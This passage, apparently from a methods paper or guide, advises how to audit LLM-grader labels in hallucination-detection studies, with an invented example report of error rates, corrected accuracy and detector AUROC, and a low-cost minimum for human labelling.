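Individual studies already follow some of the unsourced items. For example, Valjakka and colleagues released their 900 labelled answers, and Ielanskyi and colleagues include length among their detectors.

Fiedler adds that if J is low or differs clearly between models, researchers should weaken their claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the best result. Similarly, when the test for score-dependent error gives a value far from 0.5, researchers should rank the detectors on human labels or not at all.

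### A model paragraph

For an invented study of one model, one dataset and five detectors, the report could read as follows:

> The labels are meant to measure factual correctness, so an answer is incorrect if its main claim or any specific detail is false. The grader (version and full prompt in the appendix) compared 1,200 answers with TriviaQA's references and Wikipedia aliases. The results exclude another 45 responses that were refusals. Two annotators labelled a random 200 of the 1,200 answers, seeing only the question and the answer (kappa 0.82, 95% interval 0.74 to 0.90), and a third resolved their disagreements. The grader rejected 24 of 120 correct answers (20%, interval 14% to 28%) and accepted 2 of 80 incorrect ones (2.5%, interval 1% to 9%). Accuracy is 49% by the grader's labels and 60% after correction by PPI (interval 55% to 65%, including audit uncertainty). The best detector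 has an AUROC of 0.76 on the grader's labels and 0.85 on the human labels (interval 0.79 to 0.91). Among correct answers, it scored an answer the grader rejected as more suspect than one the grader accepted 54% of the time (interval 41% to 67%). It also ranks first on a second grader's labels. On the human labels, it leads the next detector by 0.03 in AUROC, but the interval includes zero, so it is unclear which of the two is better. Answer length alone has an AUROC of 0.58 on the human labels. All answers, labels and detector scores are public.

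A study with several models or datasets would put the error rates in a table.

### A cheaper minimum

A small study can do much of this in about a day. Seo and colleagues' annotators took around four minutes per example, often with long documents to read. At that pace, one person can label 100 answers in under seven hours, and short factual answers may take less time.

At minimum, a paper should label a random sample of 100 answers from the main model by hand, with a second person labelling 50 of them. It should report four counts: correct answers accepted, correct answers rejected, incorrect answers accepted and incorrect answers rejected by the grader. It should also state the criterion, the grader and prompt, the source of aliases and how refusals were treated. Running the length baseline and a second grader takes little extra work. An error rate of 8% measured on 100 answers has a margin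 of error of about 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a usable grader from one that rejects half the correct answers.

If the model is very accurate, checking time is better spent on the answers the grader rejected. In the earlier example of a model that was right on 950 of 1,000 questions, the grader marked 88 answers incorrect, and 38 of those labels were wrong. One person could check all 88 in about six hours and fix the labels without a correction formula.

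This leaves any lenient errors in place, so the researchers should also check some accepted answers. If they find no errors in a random 50, up to about 6% of the accepted answers could still be wrong. With an error rate that low, the attenuation factor would be about 0.94 or higher, compared with 0.57 before the check, provided the remaining errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. The accuracy figure could still be almost 6 points too high, and fixing that would require checking a larger sample of accepted answers.
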